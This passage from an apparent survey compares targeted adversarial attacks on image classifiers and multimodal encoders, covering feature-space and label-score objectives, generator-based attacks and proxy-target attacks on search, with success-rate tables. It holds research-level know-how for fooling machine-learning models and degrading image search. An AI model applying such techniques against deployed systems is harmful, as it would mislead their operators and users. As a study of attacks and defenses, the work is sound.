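| Surrogate | Images | Label attack | Activation Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 42.5 | 75.1 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 55.6 |
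| DenseNet-121 | ImageNet | 2.3 | 2.6 |

On CIFAR-10, matching one photograph worked much better than aiming at the label. On ImageNet, matching one photograph made ResNet-50 misclassify 80.6% of the images, compared with 47.8% for the label attack, but very few of them ended up in the chosen class.

The ImageNet attack usually failed even on the surrogate, DenseNet-121. Inkawhich and colleagues' *Supplemental Material* (2019) gives a success rate of 20.1% there, compared with 99.99% for the label attack. Of the images that succeeded on DenseNet-121, 8.6% also succeeded on ResNet-50. These account for only about 1.7 of the 2.6 percentage points in the table, and the rest came from images that had failed on the surrogate.

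Sabour and colleagues had matched single ImageNet photographs with success rates of 95% or more on the attacked model. But they used a slower optimiser and random guide images. The Activation Attack took ten steps towards the farthest example in the library, at a layer chosen for transfer. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that, with so few steps and a fixed budget, the attack got closer to its target but not close enough. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an image moved only partway towards one cat photograph can end up in any of many other classes.

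### How a single photograph misdirects the attack

A photograph's features combine what is typical of its class with what is peculiar to that picture, such as the background or lighting. Suppose that in some layer the centres of the dogs and the cats are 6 units apart, and one cat photograph lies 8 units from the cats' centre in a perpendicular direction. The photograph is then 10 units from the dogs' centre. If a dog image starts at the dogs' centre and the budget allows it to move 5 units towards the photograph, it moves 3 units in the direction of the cats' centre and 4 units in the perpendicular direction, which copies the photograph's peculiarities.

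Averaging 20 such photographs whose peculiarities are independent would shrink the sideways part from 8 units to about 1.8, and the same movement of 5 units would then gain 4.8. If each photograph were only 2 units from the centre, a single one would give a gain of 4.7, so averaging would add little.

Inkawhich and colleagues compared the angles between features of images from the same class and from different classes. On CIFAR-10, the classes formed well-separated clusters in the layers that transferred best. On ImageNet, no layer of DenseNet-121 separated the classes well, which could explain the difference between the two datasets. They concluded that moving towards one example does not necessarily lead to a large region of its class, and suggested aiming at the centroid in future work. The library already held 20 photographs of each ImageNet class, so averaging their features would have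 taken almost no extra effort.

In *Carpet-bombing patch*, Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2022) likewise say that matching a single point is sensitive to the choice of target and hard to scale to ImageNet.

### Matching features regardless of position

A photograph's peculiarities include where things are in it. A middle layer of an image classifier typically outputs a grid with a list of values, one per channel, at each position. Euclidean distance compares two grids position by position. Suppose one channel responds to cat ears and the grid has three positions. A cat on the left gives (1, 0, 0) and a cat on the right gives (0, 0, 1), so their squared distance is 2. A picture without a cat gives (0, 0, 0), whose squared distance from either cat is only 1.

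Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, object to the Activation Attack for this reason. They point out that choosing the farthest example makes the problem worse, because if an animal is on the left of the picture, the farthest example tends to be a photograph whose subject is on the right. Their attacks still aim at one photograph, the farthest of 20 in its class, but compare statistics that do not depend on position. The simpler version adds up the differences between the means and between the variances of each channel, taken over all positions.

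The other version treats each image as a set of positions. Let s₁, …, s_M be the lists of channel values at the M positions of the altered image, and t₁, …, t_M those of the target. The loss is

average of k(sᵢ, sⱼ) + average of k(tᵢ, tⱼ) − 2 × average of k(sᵢ, tⱼ),

where k measures the similarity of two positions. If k is the inner product, the three terms combine into ‖s̄ − t̄‖², the squared distance between the two images' mean features, so the comparison of sets again reduces to a comparison of centroids. If k is the squared inner product, the loss compares how strongly each pair of channels is active at the same positions. An image in which ears and fur occur together then differs from one in which they occur in separate places.

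The table gives transfer success rates in percent for a budget of about 18 levels. "Random" means the target class was chosen at random, and "second" means it was the class the classifier ranked second for the unaltered image.

| What the attack compares | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121, random | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50, second | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
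| Every position (Activation Attack) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 20.5 |
| Means and variances | 4.2 | 3.9 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| Means only | 4.4 | 3.1 | 34.4 | 35.9 |
| Pairs of channels | 6.1 | 7.4 | 38.0 | 38.2 |

Ignoring position helped in every column. With second-ranked targets, comparing the means alone gave more than 80% of the best version's improvement. The comparison is imperfect because each loss also selects its own farthest photograph from the library.

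Attacks aimed at a random ImageNet class still failed more than 90% of the time. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the label attack did slightly better than all of these methods. The choice of class mattered far more than the choice of statistics. In a separate test from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the best version's success rate fell from 38.0% for the second-ranked class to 1.7% for the last-ranked one. Xiao and Wang found a similar advantage for nearby targets in hash-based search.

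### A small classifier for each class and layer

A year after the Activation Attack, *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single target image with a model of the whole class. For each class c and layer l, its Feature Distribution Attack (FDA) trains a small network to estimate p(c | f_l(x)), the probability that the features at that layer come from an image of class c. This network has two hidden layers of 200 units and is trained on the ImageNet training set, including images of all the other classes. The attack then changes the input image to raise this probability.

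This differs from reducing an average distance because the other classes influence the target. Suppose a car photograph has the value 0 for two features, brightness and ears. Brightness averages 4 in both cat photographs and all others, while ears averages 2 in cat photographs and 0 in the others. An attack aimed at the cats' centroid would raise brightness twice as much as ears, although brightness doesn't help distinguish cats from other classes. A classifier would learn to ignore brightness, so an attack that follows the classifier would raise ears instead.

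In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and the cats and the other images form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the best classifier weights each feature by

(average in cats − average elsewhere) / variance.

A feature therefore counts more if it separates the classes clearly and varies little within them. FDA's small networks are more flexible than this formula. Unlike a centroid, they could assign a high probability for the class "crane" to both the birds and the construction machines, but a low one to the giraffes in between.

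FDA also has two variants that push the image away from its starting point. One lowers the probability of the original class at the same layer. The other rewards any change in the features, using the objective

p(c | f_l(x′)) + η ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₂ / ‖f_l(x)‖₂.

Inkawhich and colleagues trained small networks for all 1,000 classes at the best layer of two surrogates. The attacks used a budget of 16 levels and ten steps, and each source image had a random target class. These are the transfer success rates in percent:

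| Attack | DenseNet-121 → VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label attack with momentum | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| FDA | 15.5 | 18.1 | 12.6 | 6.9 |
| FDA, away from the original class | 21.7 | 23.4 | 15.9 | 10.2 |
| FDA, away from the original features | 29.0 | 30.9 | 24.3 | 15.9 |

In these tests, adding the term that pushes away from the original features roughly doubled the success rate that the class model achieved alone. The term's weight, η, was one millionth, which suggests that it mattered mainly once the small network was almost certain of the target class and its gradient had become very small.

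*On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of the Activation Attack and FDA with ten target classes. In transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the Activation Attack had a success rate of 0.0%, while the strongest variant of FDA reached 34.0%. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the rates were 2.0% and 21.0%, respectively.

A gap this large makes it very likely that the class model is a better target than one photograph. But FDA also learned from far more images, and the experiments compared one photograph with a trained classifier without testing the centroid, so they don't show how much of the gain came from averaging over the class and how much from learning what distinguishes it from other classes.

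FDA's success still depended on the choice of layer. It worked best at middle layers, just before the small networks' predictions began to agree closely with the surrogate's output. Inkawhich and colleagues interpret this as the point where the network has formed a representation of the class but has not yet adapted it to its particular decision process. Attacks from early layers caused many errors but seldom produced the chosen class. VGG-19, whose layers separated the classes least, was also the worst surrogate, with an average success rate of 2.3% over the ten classes.

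### Several layers, and classes the surrogate does not know

*Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) presents a successor that combines small networks from several layers. In the ten-class tests that Naseer and colleagues list, this raised the success rate from 34.0% to 48.3% for attacks transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, and from 21.0% to 48.3% in the opposite direction.

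*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have …* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the multi-layer attack with a surrogate that was never trained on the target class. In one test, the surrogate was trained on 15 groups of classes and the attacked model on 15 others. The attacker first runs ordinary photographs from the surrogate's classes through the attacked model and records its predictions. If the model often classifies insects as "spider", the attacker can aim for "spider" by giving an image insect features.

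Attacks on intermediate features seemed to work better here than attacks on the surrogate's output. The surrogate's exact boundary between insects and its other classes has little relevance to a model that has none of those classes, but both models may use features such as thin legs.

### Training a generator to match a class

Naseer and colleagues extended the idea with TTP (transferable targeted perturbations), which trains a generator for each target class on 50,000 source images and 1,300 photographs of that class. At each step, the training program draws a random batch from each set, passes the source images through the generator, limits the changes to 16 levels, and compares the surrogate's outputs for the two batches.

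With an ordinary ImageNet classifier as the surrogate, the outputs are 1,000 class scores, which a softmax converts into positive values that add up to 1. Let pᵢ be the result for the i-th altered image and qᵢ the result for the i-th target photograph. The main loss is

L = average over i of KL(pᵢ‖qᵢ) + KL(qᵢ‖pᵢ), where KL(p‖q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ/qⱼ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) is 0 when p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. A second loss, L_aug, applies the same formula to source images that have been randomly rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured.

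The pairs are random, so over many steps each altered image is compared with the whole collection of target photographs. The target is therefore a set, but as with the objectives based on squared distance or cosine similarity, L depends on that set only through averages. The average of KL(q‖p) over the target photographs is lowest when p equals their mean output, and the average of KL(p‖q) is lowest when p equals their geometric mean, rescaled to add up to 1. If two target photographs have "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, with the rest going to one other class, the mean is 0.70 and the rescaled geometric mean is 0.75. The best output is between these values and is the same for every altered image. L therefore pulls all the altered images towards the same output and does nothing to reproduce the variety of the class, although Naseer and colleagues describe it as matching the distribution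 of the altered images to that of the target class.

The neighbourhood loss, L_sim, does take that variety into account. It uses two tables of cosine similarities between surrogate outputs:

- Sˢᵢⱼ compares altered image i with the altered version of augmented image j.
- Sᵗᵢⱼ compares target photographs i and j.

A softmax turns each row into values that add up to 1, written S̄ˢ and S̄ᵗ, and the loss is

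L_sim = Σᵢⱼ [S̄ᵗᵢⱼ log(S̄ᵗᵢⱼ/S̄ˢᵢⱼ) + S̄ˢᵢⱼ log(S̄ˢᵢⱼ/S̄ᵗᵢⱼ)].

The generator minimises L + L_aug + L_sim. Suppose a batch has two target photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each row of their similarity table contains 1 and 0.6, which become 0.60 and 0.40. If all the altered images had the same output, each of their rows would contain 0.50 and 0.50. The penalty would be only about 0.04 per row, so L_sim only weakly discourages identical outputs.

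In the ablation, Naseer and colleagues computed the attack on ResNet-50 and tested it on a VGG-16 trained on images with painted textures, which is much harder to attack than an ordinary one. They compared TTP with GAP and CDA, two earlier generators that have the same architecture but aim at the label. With the distribution loss L alone, TTP had more than twice their success rate. Smoothing the generator's output raised the rate further, the augmented images brought another large improvement, and the neighbourhood loss added to that. A TTP generator trained for one pass through the data did better than GAP and CDA after 20 passes.

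The table shows results, in percent, for all the main feature-based attacks on the ten target classes. It also includes CDA, the stronger of the two label-based generators.

| Attack | Target | VGG-19 → DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Attack | one photograph | 0.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| FDA, best variant | class model at one layer | 3.0 | 34.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 |
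| Multi-layer FDA | class models at several layers | 6.0 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 32.1 |
| CDA | label | 17.8 | 53.7 | 75.7 | 68.6 |
| TTP | set of 1,300 photographs | 48.3 | 69.6 | 84.4 | 79.0 |

CDA did better than multi-layer FDA in every test, even though it had no special description of the class. Training on thousands of images may have helped it transfer, as it may have helped ProS-GAN in hash-based search. TTP scored 9 to 30 points higher than CDA, with the largest gain on VGG-19, the weakest surrogate. Some of this gain came from the augmented images and the smoothing, but the ablation suggests that the set target also contributed substantially.

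Because its target is a set, TTP can also use a surrogate trained without labels, which has no score for a class such as "cat". With MoCo, one such surrogate, TTP still did better than GAP and CDA, which need a surrogate trained with labels.

Success rates depend heavily on how the attacked model was trained. TTP computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded in 4.6% of cases against a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, and in 0.6% when that training was slightly stronger.

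### Aiming at the label for longer

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) argues that attacks that target a label had looked weak because researchers stopped them too early, usually after 20 steps or fewer. Non-targeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones keep improving for hundreds of steps. Zhao and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 steps, randomly resizing and padding the image at each step so that the changes would not depend on the image's exact position. They also replaced the cross-entropy loss with −z_t, the negative of the target label's score before the softmax.

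The table compares the two losses on three attacked networks, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16 levels. Each cell gives the transfer success rate in percent, first with cross-entropy and then with the label score.

| Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26.9 / 29.3 | 17.3 / 24.0 | 2.4 / 3.0 |
| 100 | 39.4 / 63.3 | 27.3 / 55.7 | 3.8 / 7.2 |
| 300 | 42.6 / 72.5 | 30.4 / 62.7 | 4.1 / 9.4 |

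The two losses performed similarly on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps, but the label score was ahead by 30 points after 300. Even the cross-entropy attack did far better here than in the FDA experiments, where a label attack transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 only 2.9% of the time. The label attack in those experiments took ten steps and used no random resizing, so the early feature-based attacks had been compared with a weak label attack.

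Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of the label score to its gradient, which does not shrink as the target class becomes more probable. With respect to z_t, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −1 + p_t, where p_t is the probability of the target class. When p_t reaches 0.99, this gradient is only −0.01, while the gradient of −z_t is always −1. This cannot be the full explanation, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so shrinking all the gradients by the same factor has no effect. The two losses also have gradients that point in different directions. Cross-entropy lowers the scores of the classes that still compete with the target on the surrogate, which may not be the main competitors on another model.

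### A label's weights as a learned class representative

The label score is less different from a feature target than it seems. In a typical classifier, the last layer computes

z_t = w_t · v + b_t,

where v is the image's embedding just before that layer, w_t is a list of weights for class t, and b_t is a constant. Raising z_t therefore means raising the inner product of the embedding with w_t. An attack on a set's average cosine similarity does the same with the mean direction of the set.

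Training builds w_t from the embeddings of the training images. With the cross-entropy loss, each image changes the weights for "cat" in proportion to

(1 − p_cat) v if the image shows a cat, and −p_cat v if it does not.

A cat image to which the network gives a cat probability of 0.3 adds 0.7 times its embedding to w_cat, while a dog image with a cat probability of 0.2 subtracts 0.2 times its embedding. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently change w_cat very little. Apart from the random starting values and any regularisation, w_cat is therefore a weighted sum of the embeddings of cats minus a weighted sum of the embeddings of other images that resemble cats, although the embeddings change during training.

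The surrogate's weights for the target class are a learned prototype, much like the prototype codes that hashing attacks train separately. The attacker does not need to train this prototype because it comes with the surrogate, and it draws on all the training images of the class, about 1,300 in ImageNet. An attack that targets the label therefore already uses a class representative. The Activation Attack replaced that representative with a single photograph and used a middle layer to try to improve transfer.

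The label score also differs from the distance to a centroid, which can't be reduced further once the attack reaches the centroid. The score is an inner product, so it can keep growing until the budget runs out. This may be one reason the attack continues to improve over 300 steps.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows how well an attack can work with the target label but no photographs of the target class. They started with a grey image, adjusted it over 300 steps to raise the network's score for one label, and added the resulting pattern to 1,000 photographs. Patterns computed on VGG-16 made that network assign an average of 65.9% of the photographs to the target class, across all 1,000 classes. The rate was 22.8% for ResNet-50 and 4.7% for Inception-v3.

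### Label score against class models

Zhao and colleagues also compared the label score with TTP, using either ResNet-50 or four ResNets together as the surrogate. Each cell gives TTP's success rate, then the label score's, in percent.

| Budget | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 79.6 / 75.9 | 78.6 / 72.5 | 92.9 / 99.4 | 89.6 / 97.7 |
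| 8 levels | 37.5 / 44.5 | 46.7 / 46.8 | 63.2 / 92.6 | 66.2 / 87.0 |

TTP was ahead only with one surrogate and the larger budget. Zhao and colleagues think it needs a large budget because it tends to draw recognisable parts of the target class into the image. Using four surrogates helped the label score much more than it helped TTP. Each surrogate has its own weights for the class, so an image has to match four separately trained class representatives to raise the score on all of them.

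Zhao and colleagues could test multi-layer FDA only with no limit on the changes to the image, starting from random noise. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, multi-layer FDA succeeded in 65.8% of cases and the label score in 84.1%. This comparison is less informative because it provides little evidence about which target works best when changes must be small.

Intermediate features can still improve a label attack. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) first attacks the label, then fine-tunes the altered image in the surrogate's feature space. For a cross-entropy attack, this raised the success rate from 44.9% to 66.3% when transferring from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, and from 11.3% to 50.3% when transferring from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16. Attacks that were already strong gained less. For an attack on the label score, the success rate rose by about ten percent when transferring from ResNet-50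 to DenseNet-121, although it nearly doubled against Inception-v3.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests several of these attacks against newer architectures, including the vision transformers ViT and Swin. It leaves out the Activation Attack, FDA and statistic alignment. The next table gives success rates in percent for attacks with a budget of 16 levels.

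| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label score | 57.2 | 22.8 | 19.4 | 2.4 | 10.5 |
| FFT (feature fine-tuning) | 97.3 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| CFM (clean feature mixup) | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 |
| TTP | 71.1 | 71.8 | 32.8 | 8.0 | 30.5 |
| M3D | 88.5 | 89.2 | 59.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |

The first three rows use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so their first column shows success on the surrogate. FFT strengthens middle-layer features that favour the target class and weakens those of the original class. CFM mixes features from ordinary photographs into those of the altered image during the attack, so that the changes must work despite the interference. M3D trains a generator against two classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them.

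Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on output scores. CFM's results fit this conclusion, but FFT's do not, since FFT succeeded less often than the label score on all four other networks in the table. CFM is also weak evidence that better targets improve transfer, because mixing in ordinary photographs makes the attack less likely to overfit but doesn't give it a new description of the class.

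The label score did much worse here than when Zhao and colleagues tested it, reaching 62.7% on VGG-16 with the same surrogate, budget and number of steps. The benchmark normally tests each loss with momentum alone, without the random resizing that Zhao and colleagues found essential. This would put the label score at a disadvantage and could also explain FFT's low scores, since fine-tuning depends on the attack that precedes it. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing methods from different categories, because attackers can combine them.

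M3D's lead over TTP also suggests that good transfer doesn't require a set of target photographs. M3D trains its generator with a classification loss, so it targets the label, and it beat TTP by 17 points on VGG-16 and 30 on Swin. The method mentioned earlier that searches for the best combination of image transformations did even better on the transformers, with 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin.

None of the five attacks in the table succeeded more than 0.2% of the time against the benchmark's adversarially trained network.

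## Multimodal encoders: when the exact target is unknown

A multimodal encoder places images, text and sound in one embedding space, so that a photograph of an elephant, the words "a photo of an elephant" and a recording of an elephant trumpeting are close together. This lets people use it for zero-shot classification, which means classifying pictures without training the encoder on their classes. They type a description of each class, and the encoder assigns a picture to the class whose description has the most similar embedding. Searching photographs by text uses the same comparison.

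An encoder used in this way has no stored weights for "elephant" that an attacker could aim at. The class representative doesn't exist until somebody types a description, so an attacker who, like the handbag seller, knows only the concept faces a distribution of possible targets.

The first attacks did not address this problem. In *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023) altered an image to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of one chosen text. They reported success rates above 99% in zero-shot classification with the ImageBind and AudioCLIP encoders. Such high rates are possible because the embeddings of a genuine photograph and its caption are only loosely aligned, and an altered image can get much closer to the caption than the photograph does.

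Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the user describes the target concept in different words from the attacker's. They introduced the Proxy Targeted Attack (PTA), which collects likely descriptions of the concept and raises the altered image's average similarity to them. In effect, this moves the image's embedding towards the centroid of the descriptions' normalised embeddings.

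### What a single description gives up

Let μ be the mean of the normalised embeddings of the descriptions a user might choose, and σ² their variance. As with any set compared by cosine similarity, an attack that perfectly matches one random description has an expected similarity to an unseen one of

‖μ‖² = 1 − σ².

So the expected similarity falls by exactly the spread of the descriptions, no matter how well the attack matches its own target. Aiming at the centroid instead gives an expected similarity of ‖μ‖.

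An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' paper gives the average similarity between two descriptions of the same target, which estimates ‖μ‖². This average was 0.78 for class descriptions and 0.40 for search queries. Aiming at the centroid would raise the expected similarity to 0.88 for classification and 0.63 for search. Search queries vary more because they usually describe a scene, such as an elephant crossing a river or one standing next to a jeep.

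Zhang and colleagues divide the single target's shortfall into two errors. Let z be the embedding of the chosen description, so that its expected similarity to an unseen one is z·μ. Let c be the cosine similarity of z and μ, and let c* be the same similarity for the most central real description. Then the shortfall is

‖μ‖ − z·μ = ‖μ‖(1 − c*) + ‖μ‖(c* − c).

The first part is the representation error, which arises because no real description lies at the mean. Every caption about an elephant adds its own details, such as the river or the jeep, and only averaging cancels them. The second part is the selection error, which arises because the attacker picked a less central description than they could have. Careful choice can remove this error but not the representation error.

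### One description against many

The main experiments used three encoders. ImageBind was trained on pairs that always include an image, and LanguageBind on pairs that always include text. One-PEACE handles images, text and sound in one shared network. The attacks altered images, with a budget of 8 levels and 100 steps.

Zhang and colleagues split the descriptions of each target into two non-overlapping sets. The attack could use only the first set, and the second supplied the class descriptions or search queries for the test. Bai and colleagues' hashing experiments had no such separation.

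PTA aimed at 10 descriptions for classification and 50 captions for search. The baseline, which is the attack from *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, aimed at one description or caption. Each cell gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with one target, then with many. For search, an attack succeeded if the altered image was the top result.

| Task and collection | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
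|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, XmediaNet | 99.6 / 99.6 | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 98.8 |
| Classification, ImageNet | 77.4 / 94.2 | 95.1 / 99.7 | 89.5 / 97.6 |
| Search, XmediaNet | 77.1 / 95.4 | 85.8 / 96.8 | 56.8 / 85.1 |
| Search, MS-COCO | 20.3 / 71.3 | 29.4 / 87.1 | 9.6 / 30.7 |

PTA has a second component, which concerns anomaly detectors, but Zhang and colleagues set its weight to zero in tests without a detector. The table covers only those tests, so the differences in it come from the target. Aiming at many targets can also make altered images easier for anomaly detectors to flag.

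On average, the set target gained 5 points in classification and 31 in search. A larger gain in search is expected from the spread of the descriptions, which is the explanation Zhang and colleagues offer. The two tasks also differ in what counts as success. In classification, the altered image only has to be closer to the elephant description than to the descriptions of other classes, so a rough match is often enough. In search, it has to be closer to the query than every photograph in the collection, including the one the query was written for.

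On ImageBind, each step of an attack targeting a set of 100 descriptions took only 0.16% longer than a step of an ordinary attack, because the attacker computes the descriptions' embeddings beforehand.

Two other attacks in the comparison, MF-ii and CrossFire, also use a single target, but theirs is a picture generated from the text. Their average success rates in classification were 37% and 35%, compared with 93% when the target was a single text, and neither ever put its image at the top of a search. An image that matches a picture of an elephant should rank about as high in a text search as that picture would, and it has to compete with many other elephant photographs. In this comparison, using a text instead of a picture made more difference than using fifty texts instead of one.

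### Known and unseen wordings

A separate ImageNet test, with a budget of 4 levels, varied the wording of the classifier's descriptions. The attack aimed at "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It succeeded 99.6% of the time when the classifier used the same words, 95.2% when the classifier's descriptions contained random words, and 80.5% when the classifier used 80 hand-written templates, such as "a drawing of the" followed by the class name.

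Aiming at the 80 templates raised that last figure only to 83.6%, so most of the drop remained even when the attacker knew the kind of wording to expect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that operators could defend against attacks by using more varied class descriptions. The result supports this suggestion, although 80% is still a high success rate for an attack.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) uses the same kind of average for defense. It moves images away from many descriptions of their own class to create harder training examples for the encoder CLIP.

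For search, Zhang and colleagues varied how much the attacker knew about the query. On MS-COCO, the attacker knew that the query would mention a boat; a boat and a person; or a boat, a person and a car. Each cell again gives the success rate for one target, then for many.

| Known keywords | ImageBind | LanguageBind | One-PEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 12.5 / 69.9 | 17.4 / 89.0 | 6.4 / 23.3 |
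| boat, person | 12.9 / 68.6 | 21.8 / 88.3 | 6.1 / 25.4 |
| boat, person, car | 34.9 / 80.4 | 49.0 / 88.0 | 19.9 / 53.1 |

More keywords leave fewer possible scenes, so the queries should spread out less. The single target did better with more keywords, as the formula predicts. On ImageBind, the set target's success rate was 5.6 times the single target's with one keyword, but only 2.3 times with three. On LanguageBind, the extra keywords didn't improve the set target's success rate, perhaps because it was already nearly 90%.

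### Getting closer to the wrong target

In another test, the attacker could not see inside the encoder and had to search for a useful change by trial and error, within a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Doubling the encoder queries from 10,000 to 20,000 lets the attack get closer to its target, so the test shows when closeness is the limiting factor.

| Task and encoder | One target, 10,000 queries | One target, 20,000 | Many targets, 10,000 | Many targets, 20,000 |
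|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, ImageBind | 33.1 | 59.9 | 34.8 | 64.3 |
| MS-COCO search, ImageBind | 7.9 | 11.6 | 20.8 | 41.8 |
| MS-COCO search, LanguageBind | 8.2 | 11.6 | 27.6 | 50.1 |

In classification, both attacks needed more queries, and the choice of target made little difference. In search, the extra 10,000 queries added more than 20 points for the set target but less than 4 for the single-target attack, which was getting closer to a caption that nobody would type into a search.

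The same weakness limits how much damage an attacker can do to a search engine as a whole. Zhang and colleagues added altered images equal to 1% of the MS-COCO collection and measured how often an ordinary query still returned the right photograph first. On ImageBind, this rate fell from 41.0% to 37.4% with single-target images and to 20.0% with PTA's. With a tenth as many images, PTA lowered the rate to 33.3%, a larger drop than the single-target attack caused with the full 1%.

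The gap in search was even wider for altered sound recordings, where the single target succeeded 0.3% of the time and the set target 65.3%, though both attacks succeeded every time in classification. Text is harder to alter gradually. When the attacks changed up to 10% of a text's tokens (words or parts of words), the single target succeeded 10.7% of the time in search and the set target 24.3%. In transfer tests between image encoders, the set target outperformed the single target by 0.5 to 13 points.

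### The most central real caption

All of these comparisons use a single target chosen without looking for a good one, as Bai and colleagues did with hash codes. The revised paper adds a test in which Zhang and colleagues chose the caption nearest the centroid from 50, 500 or 5,000 candidates and aimed at it alone. They ran the test on MS-COCO with ImageBind and averaged the results over three common concepts.

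The expected similarity in the table is an estimate for an image that matches its target perfectly. It is the measured similarity to the centroid multiplied by ‖μ‖, which is about 0.66 here, as estimated from a random caption's average similarity to the centroid.

| Target | Similarity to the centroid | Expected similarity to an unseen query | Success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random caption | 0.66 | 0.44 | 14.1 |
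| Most central of 50 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 13.0 |
| Most central of 500 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 17.7 |
| Most central of 5,000 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 18.1 |
| Many captions (PTA) | about 0.99 | 0.65 | 49.0 |

The 0.99 in the last row, for the mean of 50 random captions, is also an estimate. On these figures, choosing the best of 5,000 captions removes a little under 40% of the random caption's shortfall in similarity, which is the part due to selection error. A larger pool would barely reduce the rest, which is representation error, since a hundredfold increase in candidates raised the similarity to the centroid only from 0.76 to 0.79.

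Choosing a single caption carefully raised the success rate by 4 points, while targeting the set raised it by 35. A query returns the altered image first only if that image scores higher than every genuine photograph, so a modest gain in similarity may change few rankings. The best of 50 captions did slightly worse than a random one, which suggests that differences of a few points in this test are noise. The 31-point gap between the best single caption and the set is too large to be noise.

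The hashing experiments did not establish how much of the set target's advantage was due to the exemplar being weak. For search queries, almost all of the advantage remains when the exemplar is the best of 5,000.

It also shows that averaging needs only a few captions to get close to the centroid. If captions are independent draws from this distribution, the mean of three random ones has a similarity of about 0.84 to the centroid, higher than that of the most central real caption among 5,000.

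### How many descriptions are enough

A further test varied the number of captions on MS-COCO, using ImageBind and no anomaly detector. Two variants made the attacker's sample less representative. In the first, the captions came from a narrow context, such as "elephant" captions that all mentioned a forest. In the second, the sample was unchanged, but the test used the real queries farthest from the average embedding of ordinary photographs of the concept. The table gives success rates in percent.

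| Captions | Estimated similarity to the centroid | Representative sample | Narrow sample | Distant queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 33.1 | 28.5 | 19.8 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 50.5 | 45.1 | 32.4 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 67.3 | 62.3 | 46.8 |

The estimates in the second column use the same ‖μ‖ as before and assume a representative sample. They rise quickly and then level off, but success still rose steeply between 10 and 20 captions. This fits the earlier sign that small gains in similarity can matter a great deal near the top of a ranking. In the main experiment, 50 captions gave 71.3% on the same encoder and collection. If the two tests are comparable, going from 20 to 50 captions added only 4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a few dozen captions are enough.

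They attribute the plateau to bias in the attacker's sample, the part of the error that more captions from the same source cannot reduce. In the table, more captions improved the results in every column, but gaps between the columns remained. With 20 captions, the narrow sample still lowered the result by 5 points, and the distant queries lowered it by 20.

Bias is probably not the whole explanation in the main experiment, where the attacker's captions and the test queries came from the same collection. Even if the attacker estimated the centroid perfectly, the queries would still be scattered around it, and the perturbation budget may be too small for the image's embedding to reach it.

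The matching test for classification is harder to interpret because it counted only altered images that an anomaly detector also missed, so it mixed the effects of PTA's two components. With ordinary class descriptions, success rose from 86.0% with one description to 96.7% with six, then fell to 95.4% with ten. Elaborate descriptions in the style of ChatGPT (a "majestic African elephant" in a savanna) lowered success by 7 points with one description but by less than 1 point with ten. Descriptions with random endings, such as "a photo of an elephant, which is banana", lowered it by 14 points with one and by 9 with ten.

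Unexpectedly, the random endings did not average out, and the consistent style did not leave a lasting bias. Perhaps the random endings move all the descriptions in a similar direction, away from anything a person would write, adding bias as well as noise.

### An unrepresentative set

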